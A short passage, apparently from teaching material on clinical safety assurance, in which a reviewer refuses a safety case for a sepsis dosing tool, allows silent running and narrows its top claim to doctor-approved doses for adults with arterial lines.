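The reviewer should refuse this safety case but could allow silent running, which would supply some of the missing evidence without affecting anyone's treatment. If the repairs succeed, the top claim might become "The tool is acceptably safe at level 1 on the Festor scale for adults with sepsis who have an arterial line, from 8 am to 8 pm, when a doctor approves each dose before it reaches the pump." Doctors would not use the tool for patients with heart failure until the manufacturer had results for them. The reviewer would record that restriction beside the signature, with the tool's version and the next review date.
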